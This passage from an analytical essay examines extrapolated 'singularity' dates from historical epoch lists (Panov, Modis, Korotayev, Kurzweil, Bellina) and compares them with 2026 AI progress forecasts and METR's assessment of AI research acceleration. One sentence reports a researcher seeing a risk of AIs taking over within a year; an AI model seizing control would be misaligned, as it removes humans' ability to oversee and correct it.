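| Middle Ages to modern period | 190 to 425 | 2.2 | 280 |
| Modern period to steam and electricity | 425 to 1,100 | 2.6 | 210 |
| Steam and electricity to information revolution | 1,100 to 2,500 | 2.3 | 190 |
| Information revolution to 1991 | 2,500 to 5,400 | 2.2 | 155 |

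The link has been fairly consistent since the Iron Age. In each interval, the population roughly doubled or grew a little more than that, and the total was between 155 and 280 billion person-years. The two earliest intervals fit badly, partly because Korotayev's curve gives 20 million people at the beginning of farming, five times the atlas's figure.

Fomin's matching averages are weaker evidence than they seem. In the table, the population grows by an average factor of 2.8 between epochs, the same as Fomin's figure, but the intervals over this period shorten by an average factor of only 2.2. The shortening factor of 2.67 comes from the whole list, including dinosaurs and early apes. Even a perfect match would be little evidence for the particular epochs. A compiler who added an epoch to every interval would lower both averages together, and one who spaced arbitrary dates evenly on a logarithmic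 timeline would also find that the population had grown by a similar factor each time.

For the biological epochs, Fomin replaces people with "evolutionary units", but nobody has counted these back to the origin of life. At best, the link with population explains only the human epochs in the list.

### What slower population growth would do to epochs

If the epoch rate is proportional to population, the singularity date of 2027 can't be right. Korotayev counted the matching date from von Foerster's population curve as support for the epoch lists, but population no longer follows that curve, so the epoch rate shouldn't either.

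The link predicts how often epochs should occur now. At 210 billion person-years per epoch, a population of 8.3 billion would take about 25 years to produce one. The range since the Iron Age, 155 to 280 billion, gives intervals of 19 to 34 years. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, which would shorten the typical interval to about 20 years. After that, intervals would lengthen as the population shrank. Korotayev's curve for Panov's list, by contrast, requires an unlimited number of epochs before the end of 2027.

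So the break in population growth should have ended the acceleration. New epochs would continue to arrive at about the pace of the late twentieth century or slightly faster, because the number of potential inventors is still the largest in history. Korotayev goes further and expects a long-term slowdown.

The number of researchers has grown much faster than the population, and may matter more. But in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated that research effort in the United States had increased 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had not increased, so each further improvement took more work than the last. If that also applies to epochs, each one will need more person-years than the one before, and a larger share of researchers in the population would only offset that increase.

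The acceleration could resume if machines could do research. Kremer's feedback broke down because higher incomes led to fewer births, but a richer economy could build more machine researchers. Their inventions would raise output further, and growth could again become faster than exponential. Its speed would depend on the cost of the machines and the difficulty of the remaining problems. Neither two thousand years of population figures nor a list of epochs contains any information about these, so a singularity that came about in this way could fall in 2027 only by coincidence.

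## What the curve is taken to mean at the singularity date

The fitted curve must fail by t*. Even researchers who accept that epochs have been speeding up disagree about what comes next. Their views range from expecting an explosion of machine intelligence to thinking that a slowdown began in the 1970s.

### Kurzweil's route to 2045

Kurzweil expects change to become explosive but not infinite. He illustrates this with the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network was still on the same smooth exponential curve, but its doubling from 10 million to 20 million nodes transformed the world.

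In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil sets the singularity at 2045 because he forecasts that the machine intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He doesn't take the date from the epochs, since he rejects extending the line on his log-log charts. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation behind the forecast from the book. It starts with an estimate that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which comes to about 10²⁶ for all of humanity.

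| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| World spending on computing per year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New computing power per year (calculations per second) | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | about equal | a billion times more |

Kurzweil doesn't count the early 2030s as the singularity, because he thinks human intelligence will not yet have expanded enough. AI Impacts could find no reason why computers should transform the world when they exceed human intelligence a billionfold if they would not do so when they equal it. It also points out that he compares the whole of humanity with the computers built in one year, not with all those in use. He argues that brain research will supply the necessary software, but he doesn't show that it will do so in time.

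The hardware forecast also conflicts with Kurzweil's own growth rate. It requires the computing power that $1,000 buys to grow a billionfold in about thirteen years, between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. Kurzweil says that information technology doubles in power about once a year, and by his own arithmetic a billionfold increase takes thirty years at that rate, which would put the date in the early 2060s. For the date to be 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double about every five months.

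In a later book, Kurzweil kept the 2045 date but described the change differently. He predicted that by then people will connect their brains directly to AI and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold". He also expects a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029. That year matches Korotayev's date for the Modis list, but Kurzweil bases it on computers and brain research, so the match doesn't support the epoch curve.

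When Kurzweil discusses the pace of history, his rule gives no singularity date. He says that the rate of major technological change doubles every decade, so after 2000 the world would make twenty years' worth of progress (at the pace of 2000) in fourteen years, and another twenty years' worth in seven. If each gap kept halving, the series would end in 2028. But his rule describes ordinary exponential growth, under which the first four gaps are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the sum of the gaps grows without limit.

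### A deeper turning point, or the end of a pattern

Akop Nazaretyan took the curve much more literally. He worked in Big History, which treats the universe, life and humanity as a single story divided into "thresholds". Farming is the seventh threshold and the modern revolution is the eighth. Korotayev reports that Nazaretyan expected a ninth, much deeper than either, around the middle of this century. Nazaretyan wrote that the hyperbola then "turns into a vertical" and that the intervals between epochs vanish.

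A long pattern, even one billions of years old, can end without an event larger than any single epoch within it. The hyperbolic growth of world population, for example, ended when birth rates fell.

Nazaretyan also overstated the support for his date. He said that nearly all researchers who had extrapolated the curve arrived at a mid-century date, and cited Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil for the pattern. Korotayev objects that Snooks never calculated a singularity date, that Kurzweil never extrapolated the hyperbola, and that Panov's date was 2004.

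Panov more cautiously read t* as the end of a regularity that had lasted four billion years, after which evolution must take some other course. If the regularity was real, he is almost certainly right, but his conclusion is of very little use for predicting the future, because a collapse, a plateau or a takeover by machines would each end the regularity.

Panov therefore had to base his ideas about what comes next on something other than the curve. Soon after publishing his date, he began to study the slowing growth of science and technology. In his essays on "post-singular" civilisations, he suggested that discoveries would become too expensive for science to keep its former pace, and that knowledge received from extraterrestrial civilisations might one day revive it. Korotayev and LePoire suggest that if civilisations generally slow down after such a point, this might help to explain why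 we have found no sign of others.

### An inflection that may already have passed

Korotayev accepts the hyperbola but does not expect an explosion. He reads t* as a sign of an inflection, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. His main argument is an analogy with population, whose growth followed a hyperbola with nearly the same t* but began to slow decades before that date. He concludes that the succession of epochs has probably begun to slow as well. He dates the change in both population and world output to 1973, and cites economists and historians of technology who have found slower growth since then.

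David LePoire of Argonne National Laboratory reached a similar view in *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity*. He attributed the slowdown to costlier energy, scarcer resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the expense of looking after the environment. He expected change to continue, because only half of the discoveries have been made at the middle of an S-shaped curve. If life, humans and technological civilisation were the first three phases, three more should follow.

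A slower pace might also be pleasant, because people and organisations would suffer less of the stress that rapid change causes. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* describes some of this stress: equipment becomes obsolete, firms invest for the short term, and new technology goes into use before anyone has tested it properly.

The epoch lists provide little evidence of a slowdown in 1973. The last interval on Panov's list runs from 1950 to 1991, and Korotayev's formula gives the same length, 41 years. If the acceleration had ended in 1973, about halfway through, the interval should have been longer. One interval isn't enough to rule out a slowdown, but Korotayev's case for one rests on population and economic data, not on the epochs.

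It is also unclear what the date then adds. If the inflection came in 1973, it preceded the fitted dates by more than fifty years, and that gap cannot be predicted from the hyperbola. A researcher could not have worked out from a t* of 2027 alone that the inflection would come in 1973 rather than 1900 or 2020.

### Modis's S-shaped curve

Of these researchers, only Modis built the slowdown into the fitted curve. He used a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that progress on this curve is proportional both to what already exists and to the share that remains to be discovered. In the early stages nearly everything remains, so growth speeds up as discoveries accumulate. Later the remaining share shrinks and growth slows.

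Modis argued in 2002 that complexity should grow in this way. A complex organism creates openings for more complexity around it, so complexity multiplies "like a pair of rabbits". But a network with too many connections becomes less able to adapt, which suggests a limit. Arguing later against the singularity, Modis added that societies rein in runaway trends, as they did with road deaths and AIDS. These are good reasons to expect a limit, but they don't show that complexity is already halfway to it.

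His curve for the total complexity reached by epoch number x is

K/(1 + e^(−a(x − m))).

K is the ceiling, a is the steepness and m is the midpoint. He fitted the bell-shaped slope of this curve to the complexity that each epoch added. He defines that complexity as one divided by the interval to the next epoch, so he was in effect fitting the epoch rate. The fit gave a steepness of 0.77 and a midpoint of 27.89, just before epoch 28 (the internet), which puts the peak in about 1990.

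The fitted bell curve peaks at 0.0266 epochs per year, so successive epochs can never be less than about 38 years apart. After the peak, the intervals lengthen again. The table shows the forecasts from 2002 and those from Modis's 2024 paper on entropy, which also gives dates for a curve without a ceiling.

| Epoch | Years after the previous epoch (S-curve) | S-curve date, 2002 | S-curve date, 2024 | Date without a ceiling, 2024 |
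|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 38 | 2038 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 45 | 2083 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 69 | 2152 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 124 | – | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 245 | – | 2515 | 2021 |

The fit did not change, but the S-curve dates moved by five or six years because Modis first counted from 2000 and later from 1995, the date of the internet epoch.

The curve does not show what the forecast epochs will be. For 2033, Modis suggested a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and space travel, and for 2078, teleportation or the creation of life. But the timeline he had received from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer ended with two undated future events: humans devastate other species and the environment, and then humans disappear. Modis noted that these could fall on the same two dates.

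### Why half an S-curve looks like a hyperbola

Modis describes the curve that has no ceiling as exponential, while Korotayev argues that the same epochs follow a hyperbola. They are describing the same pattern on different axes. Modis plots the rate against the number of each epoch rather than the year, and a rate that grows by the same factor from one epoch to the next is exponential on that axis. But in calendar time each step is shorter than the last, so the rate rises hyperbolically.

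Modis's fitted factor in 2002 was 2.13, so his "exponential" is a geometric progression like Panov's, with a smaller shortening factor. It also has a singularity date, because its forecasts in the table converge on about 2021. Modis noticed the convergence in 2002, when he was still counting from 2000. He wrote that people alive in 2026 would have seen all the change that can ever happen, and he took the absurdity of this as evidence for the S-curve. The absurdity is a good reason to expect the progression to fail, but a later peak or a long plateau would avoid it equally well.

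An S-curve drawn against epoch number begins as the same progression. Far below the ceiling, the share still to be discovered is almost 100 per cent, so it has no visible effect. The next table shows, for Modis's steepness of 0.77, how much longer the S-curve's intervals are than those of a progression that continues at its early pace.

| Epochs before the midpoint | Extra length of the S-curve's interval |
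|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 1 | 114% |
| 0 | 300% |

Korotayev's hyperbola typically differs from the intervals on the Modis list by about a fifth. The S-curve therefore stays within the usual scatter until roughly three epochs before its midpoint, and only the last two or three intervals can distinguish the two curves. The previous two dozen intervals, which produce the high R², fit both, so the long record before the Renaissance cannot rule out either an approaching peak or continued acceleration.

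Modis reported a confidence level of 70 per cent for the logistic fit and 30 per cent for the exponential. Each figure comes from a chi-squared test and gives the probability of errors at least as large as those observed if that curve were true, not the probability that the curve is right. By that standard, 30 per cent is an acceptable result, and the two figures add up to 100 only by coincidence.

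A direct comparison favours the S-curve more strongly. The S-curve's chi-squared value, which measures total error, is 20.2, compared with 28.3 for the exponential, a large improvement for one extra adjustable number. But Modis says the two curves differ noticeably only at the last data point, the 45 years between the transistor and the internet, which the exponential puts at 29 years. The statistical case for a peak therefore depends mainly on one interval, whose margin of error Modis set arbitrarily.

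### A peak that moves with the present

If complexity peaked in about 1990, later fits should also put the peak there. Modis refitted the curve in 2026 to his newer list of 14 human epochs, which ends with AI in 2023. The midpoint is now 13.71, between the internet (epoch 13) and AI (epoch 14). The calculation that gave 1990 in the first fit now gives about 2015. The peak moved 25 years later between fits made 24 years apart, as one would expect if the curve always bends near the end of the list. The shortest possible interval also fell, from 38 years to 27.

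Modis has weak support from another list. In 2002 he fitted an S-curve to 13 evolutionary transitions that Richard Coren had compiled, and got a midpoint of 1860. He called the agreement with 1990 exceptionally good for such a coarse list, but also fortuitous. Coren's last two transitions, printing and digital computing, are five hundred years apart, and 1860 falls between them.

AI's place on the curve has also changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) put AI at the start of the downward slope and expected it to add somewhat less complexity than the internet. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) judged their contributions comparable, and in 2026 he expected AI to add more than the internet.

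These judgements don't depend on anything AI does. Under his definition, the internet's contribution is one divided by the 28 years from 1995 to 2023, and AI's is one divided by the number of years from 2023 to the next epoch. AI therefore outranks the internet if that epoch comes before 2051. In 2023 he forecast it for about 2052, and in 2026 for about 2050, which reverses the order.

Modis also links the peak to population. In his logistic fit, the yearly increase in population was greatest in 1997, and complexity peaks 23 to 25 years later. He explains the delay as the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing. In his original fit, however, complexity peaked in 1990, seven years before the yearly increase in population did.

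### The entropy argument

In 2024 Modis added a physical argument for a peak. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and a system has higher entropy when its parts can be arranged in more ways. In a closed system, entropy rises until it reaches a maximum. Modis uses "complexity" here to mean how hard the system is to describe at a given moment.

His main example is a cup of coffee with cream, which the physicist Sean Carroll and two colleagues had studied by simulation. While the cream lies on top, entropy is low and the cup is easy to describe. Once the two have mixed completely, entropy is at its maximum and the cup is again easy to describe. In between, the cream forms swirls and tendrils that take a long description. Complexity therefore rises and then falls, while entropy only rises.

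In 2026 he gave a simpler example, a die that people throw for centuries. As its corners wear down, it can also come to rest on a corner, which makes the result harder to describe. Eventually it becomes a ball that always lands the same way.

Modis proposes that complexity is the rate at which entropy increases. If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity then follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the S-curve's midpoint. He treats the running total of complexity from his 28 epochs as something close to the world's entropy. That total had, by his fit, reached 50.1 per cent of its final value in 1990, so he concludes that complexity will now decline.

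The examples show that complexity can fall while disorder increases, but not that human society is near its peak complexity, because that date comes entirely from the epoch fit. The relation between entropy and complexity also follows from the definitions Modis chose, and in 2026 he acknowledged that it doesn't hold rigorously in every case. Society also isn't a closed system like the cup. The Earth receives energy from the Sun, which allows order to grow here while entropy increases elsewhere. Modis accepts that his epochs describe an open system, so the law that entropy must rise to a maximum doesn't apply to them directly.

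The argument gives an implausible result when applied to the whole universe. In 2002, Modis inferred from the curve's symmetry that the universe has roughly another 15 billion years left. But in 2024 he placed the end of entropy's growth after the black holes have evaporated. Physicists calculate that a black hole as heavy as the Sun would take about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate, so the present is far from the middle of that time scale.

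### New things from combinations of old ones

Bellina and colleagues start from a mechanism instead of a curve. They use the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory that every new thing combines things that came before it. At any time, the only new things possible are those one step away from what already exists, which Kauffman calls the "adjacent possible". Each new thing can then be combined with others, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of things.

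The model leads to a hyperbola in four steps:

1. Suppose there are n things. They can form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of any size, if a single thing counts as one. Three things give seven combinations: three singles, three pairs and one set of three.
2. Larger combinations are less likely to work. If a combination of i things has a weight of pⁱ, where p is between 0 and 1, the weighted total is (1 + p)ⁿ − 1.
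3. The rate y at which new things appear is proportional to this total. Once n is large, each new thing multiplies the rate by 1 + p.
4. In continuous time, this gives dy/dt = sy², where s is the natural logarithm of 1 + p. This is the equation for a hyperbola, so the rate becomes infinite at a finite t*.

The number of things never becomes infinite if the model moves in steps of fixed length. Suppose there is one thing at the start, and every combination succeeds at every step. The number of things then goes from 1 to 2, 5, 36 and 68,719,476,771. The next number has about 21 billion digits but is still finite. If new things instead start combining as soon as they appear, the number becomes infinite at the end of the first step, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

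The singularity therefore depends on the assumption that new things can be used immediately. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. People need time to build an invention, spread it and learn to combine it with others, so Bellina and colleagues have good reason to distrust the infinity.

Their analysis of American patents shows that combination alone is not enough for hyperbolic growth either. They treat each patent as a combination of technology codes, the categories the patent office assigns to inventions. The number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes, but the number of codes increased only linearly until about 1980. Patents therefore grew exponentially over time, without a singularity. Growth can become hyperbolic only when the products of combination also serve as ingredients, and in this model new patents don't become ingredients for later ones.

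For the epoch lists, the ingredients are the epochs themselves. This is hard to take literally, because it is unclear what events such as the first orangutans and the fall of Rome could produce in combination. The numbers don't match well either. For the Modis list, the fitted p is 0.67, so each epoch should multiply the rate by 1.67, but on the list the rate roughly doubles each time. This difference builds up over 26 epochs, and with the published values the combination rule gives an interval of about 16,000 years after the transistor, instead of 45. Bellina and colleagues attribute errors of this kind to using a continuous equation across very long intervals, and instead reconstruct the sequence from the rate equation. That equation fits the list well, but the rate is no longer tied to the number of combinations.

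Their conclusion about t* doesn't depend on this fit. They agree that real growth will probably slow because resources are finite, but their equations have no term for resources, so t* can't reflect how much of any resource is left. They call the date "practically unrelated" to any limit or slowdown.

Two societies could have identical epochs up to 1995, but one could run out of a vital resource in 2000 and the other in 2020. A fit to their lists would give both the same t*, although their growth would slow twenty years apart. The same objection applies to Korotayev's reading of t* as a sign of an inflection. To predict the slowdown, a researcher would have to measure its causes, such as birth rates, energy supplies or the cost of new discoveries.

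## Comparing the forecasts with events up to 2026

The last epoch on the Modis list is the internet, in 1995, which leaves thirty-one years of later events to test the fitted curves against. A curve's singularity date, t*, is a poor test because every curve must fail before reaching it. The epochs that a curve places before t* are more useful because each has its own predicted date.

### The epochs due after 1995

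In Korotayev's formula for the Modis list, an interval is the number of years left until 2029 divided by 2.054. Starting from the internet, the next four epochs follow in four steps:

1. In 1995, 34 years were left. Dividing by 2.054 gives an interval of 16.6 years, so the next epoch was due in mid-2011.
2. That left 17.4 years and gives an interval of 8.5 years, so another was due in early 2020.
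3. That left 9.0 years and gives an interval of 4.4 years, so a third was due in mid-2024.
4. That left 4.6 years and gives an interval of 2.2 years, so a fourth was due in August 2026.

The formula puts the next two epochs in October 2027 and May 2028, and infinitely many more before the start of 2029. It is typically off by a fifth of an interval, so the exact months mean little, but about four new epochs should have occurred by December 2026. Three of the four were due by the time Korotayev republished his analysis in 2025, but he used the same two lists, which still ended in the 1990s.

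When extended from 1991, his formula for the Panov list gives very different results depending on whether "2027" means the start or the end of that year. If t* is the start of 2027, the formula predicts eight new epochs by early December 2026, four of them in 2026 alone. If t* is the end of 2027, it predicts only four by the same date.

The stepwise model by Bellina and colleagues gives later dates because it starts from the actual length of the last interval, 45 years. Korotayev's formula has a fixed end date, so an epoch that begins late shortens the interval after it. His curve places the internet in 1988, seven years too early, and then allows only 16.6 years for the next epoch.

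| New epoch | Korotayev's formula | Bellina and colleagues, as published | The same, with Modis's dates | Modis's S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2011 | 2045 | 2025 | 2033 |
| Second | 2020 | 2065 | 2045 | 2078 |
| Third | 2024 | – | – | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2026 | – | – | 2270 |
| Number due by December 2026 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These forecasts differ enough for a count of new epochs to decide between them. The difficulty is that somebody has to do the counting.

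### Which events could count as epochs

In his paper on entropy, Modis wrote that the previous 25 years had brought many small milestones but nothing comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He treated this as evidence against the singularity, because there should have been five new epochs if the progression had no ceiling. His 2026 list, however, includes a new epoch, artificial intelligence in 2023.

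If that is the only new epoch, it contradicts both his S-curve, which allowed no new epoch before 2033, and Korotayev's formula, which gave an interval of 16.6 years. The actual interval was 28 years, 69 per cent too long. The largest error among the 26 intervals used to fit the formula was 54 per cent too long, for the interval between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*. The corrected stepwise forecast of 2025 comes closest, though Bellina and colleagues published 2045.

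A defender of Korotayev's formula could easily find four epochs instead of one. Neural networks and CRISPR gene editing both had their breakthroughs in 2012. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines in late 2020. AI models that reason at length before answering appeared in 2024, and in 2026 AI began to speed up AI research noticeably. Each of these four dates is within a fifth of an interval of the date the formula forecasts.

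This match is very weak evidence for the forecasts. A margin of 20% on either side gives windows 6.6, 3.4, 1.7 and 0.9 years wide. Anyone who can name one major event per year is certain to have one for each of the first three windows and very likely to have one for the fourth. Anyone defending the match would also have to explain why the smartphone, which reached the mass market in 2007, doesn't count.

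A list that groups events as broadly as Modis's can't confirm the last stretch of the curve, even if the curve is right. His epoch of 1950 covers about 18 years, from the Second World War to Sputnik. Grouping recent events as broadly would put everything from 2012 to 2026 into one epoch, so the list couldn't contain intervals of two or four years.

The best outside judgement of AI's importance comes from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts estimated how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver on which credit cards rank as a technology of the decade.

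| Rank | Example | Experts' average probability for AI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% |
| Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% |
| Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% |

Modis's epoch of 1900 includes electricity, so any of these ranks would probably put AI on his list. On that reading, the experts see a 70 per cent chance that AI will amount to an epoch by 2040. The panel's superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, put the chance at about 66 per cent. Both figures are for a single epoch, whereas Korotayev's formula implies four by now and infinitely many by 2029.

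### Singularity dates that have already passed

Several of the calculated dates have passed. The table shows how each author has responded, or would probably respond given their published views.

| Singularity date | Calculation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Nielsen, world output | Output left the curve around 1950 |
| 1981 | Grinchenko, levels of a hierarchy | Development has slowed since then |
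| 2004 ± 15 | Panov, epoch list | An old regularity has ended and evolution must take another course |
| 2005 | Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina, world output | Growth had begun to slow in 1973 |
| 2016 ± 3 | Bellina and colleagues, Panov list | The date depends on where the list ends |
| 2018 | Grinin and colleagues, production phases | The singularity occurred and a slowdown followed |
| About 2021 | Modis, progression without a ceiling | Its failure supports the S-curve |
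| 13 November 2026 | Von Foerster and his students, world population | The exact day was a joke, and something had to slow growth |

Both of Henry Adams's dates, 1921 and 2025, have passed. The margins of error given by Panov and by Bellina and colleagues both ended in 2019. Von Foerster's extends to 2032, but population growth is now too far below his curve for the forecast to come true by then.

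None of these authors said in advance which event had to happen by the predicted date, so they need not treat a passed date as a serious failure. Bellina and colleagues, who are the most candid about this, explain that their date of 2016 fell in the past because the data they used for it stop in 1950. They call such dates ambiguous and arbitrary. They also warn against counting coincidences as successes. For example, they consider it a coincidence that the date of 2005 for output came close to the financial crisis of 2008.

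In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) expected a "polyfurcation", a point from which several futures branch off, "somewhere near the middle of the twenty-first century". This date is so vague that nothing that happens in the 2020s could count against the forecast.

Korotayev makes a clearer claim, that t* indicates a slowdown. If technological progress speeds up greatly in the late 2020s and keeps accelerating, his interpretation will be wrong, even if people remember 2029 as the year of the singularity.

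### The years 2027 to 2029 and the AI forecasts

Some AI forecasters now expect dramatic changes in the same years. Much of their evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

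Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on an index of capabilities has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. For all developers' models together, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

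Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

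They reached their date for the AI researcher in several ways:

| What they extrapolated | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| The boost to software research per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The boost that staff say AI gives their work | Mid-2028 |
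| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods all rely on what AI systems can do now and how fast they are improving, rather than on historical epochs such as farming or the printing press, so the forecasts change with new evidence. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) shows that Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. For example, Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that can replace human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Korotayev's date of 2029 has not changed since 2018 because his data end in 1995.

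Other forecasters give later dates. Assuming artificial general intelligence comes this century, the median expert on the LEAP panel put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. LEAP defines it as affordable AI that can outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment. Experts expected the best model by the end of 2026 to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

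After METR's report, several people moved their forecasts to earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AIs taking over within a year. He also found many sceptics.

If AI takes over research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, that would be only weak evidence for the epoch curve, because the curve did little to rule out other dates. Scatter alone gives Korotayev's dates a 95 per cent range of about 2000 to 2075. If we had thought every year from 2000 to 2100 equally likely, and the curve ruled out only the last 25, an arrival in 2027 would raise the odds in the curve's favour by a third. The same arrival would have multiplied the odds in favour of a narrower forecast, of 2025 to 2029, by 20.

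If we assume that AI progress speeds up in step with the epoch rate, a hyperbola that ends at the start of 2029 implies that progress between October 2025 and October 2026 would be about 1.5 times as fast as in METR's earlier period. The factor is 3.4 for a hyperbola that ends at the start of 2027 and 1.05 for one that ends in 2050. METR's estimate of 1.9 therefore fits a date in the late 2020s much better than 2050.

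But a single jump in speed followed by steady progress would produce the same ratio. There is also no good reason to expect one company's models to follow a curve fitted to epochs of biological and human history. Later data will provide a better test. If t* is 2029, the speed of October 2026 should double by late 2027 and double again by mid-2028.

### Curves fitted to AI data

In February 2026, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026) looked for a singularity in measurements of AI rather than in historical epochs. The paper was half a joke and included a countdown in milliseconds. Its five measures were scores on a general-knowledge test called MMLU, the amount of text a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of papers on the preprint site arXiv about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

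For each measure, Pedersen fitted a hyperbola with an added constant:

k/(t* − t) + c

With the constant c, the fit does not have to produce a date for the singularity. As t* moves far into the future, the curve becomes almost a straight line, so the best t* for a steadily rising measure is at infinity. Without c, a simple hyperbola can give a date even for a straight line. For example, a quantity that grows steadily from 1 to 2 in ten years reaches only 3 after twenty, but the simple hyperbola through the first two values becomes infinite in year 20.

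Four of the five measures fitted a straight line better than any hyperbola. Only the number of papers on emergence gave a best-fit date, a Tuesday in 2034. Pedersen concluded that human excitement was growing hyperbolically while the machines improved at a constant rate. Some of the data were limited, since the measure for code had only two points and the MMLU scores were approaching their maximum. Pedersen later corrected three of the MMLU scores, but this did not change the date, which depended only on the papers.

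The time between releases is the measure most like an epoch list, and it gave no singularity date, though the data predate METR's finding that progress had sped up. Pedersen's rule for choosing a date is biased towards finding one, because it excludes every measure without a singularity. The more measures someone tries, the more likely one is to produce a date by chance.

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of overlapping S-curves, mainly to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They found three waves, with midpoints in about 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. They forecast that the present wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough starts another, and concluded that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

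The S-curves fit far better than a single exponential, with an R² of 0.9996 compared with 0.945. But a log-periodic law, the kind that Johansen and Sornette fitted to population, reached 0.9995. On a score that also penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the S-curves got 168.6 and the log-periodic law 168.9. The log-periodic law has a built-in critical date and the S-curves don't, so the data fit a wave that fades about as well as they fit growth that heads towards a singularity.

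The predicted peak also comes just after the data end, as in Modis's fits. METR's figures contradict a peak in 2024 if the speed of AI development means how fast the models improve. But Jin and colleagues counted notable systems, and that number could level off while the improvement from one system to the next grows.

They checked their result against the cumulative number of AI papers on arXiv, and again found a peak in about 2024 and a decline from about 2035. Pedersen used papers from the same site and got a curve that becomes infinite in 2034. Their count covers all AI papers up to 2023, while Pedersen's covers recent papers on a single fashionable topic. But the choice of formula determined much of the outcome, because an S-curve has to level off eventually and a hyperbola with a finite t* cannot.
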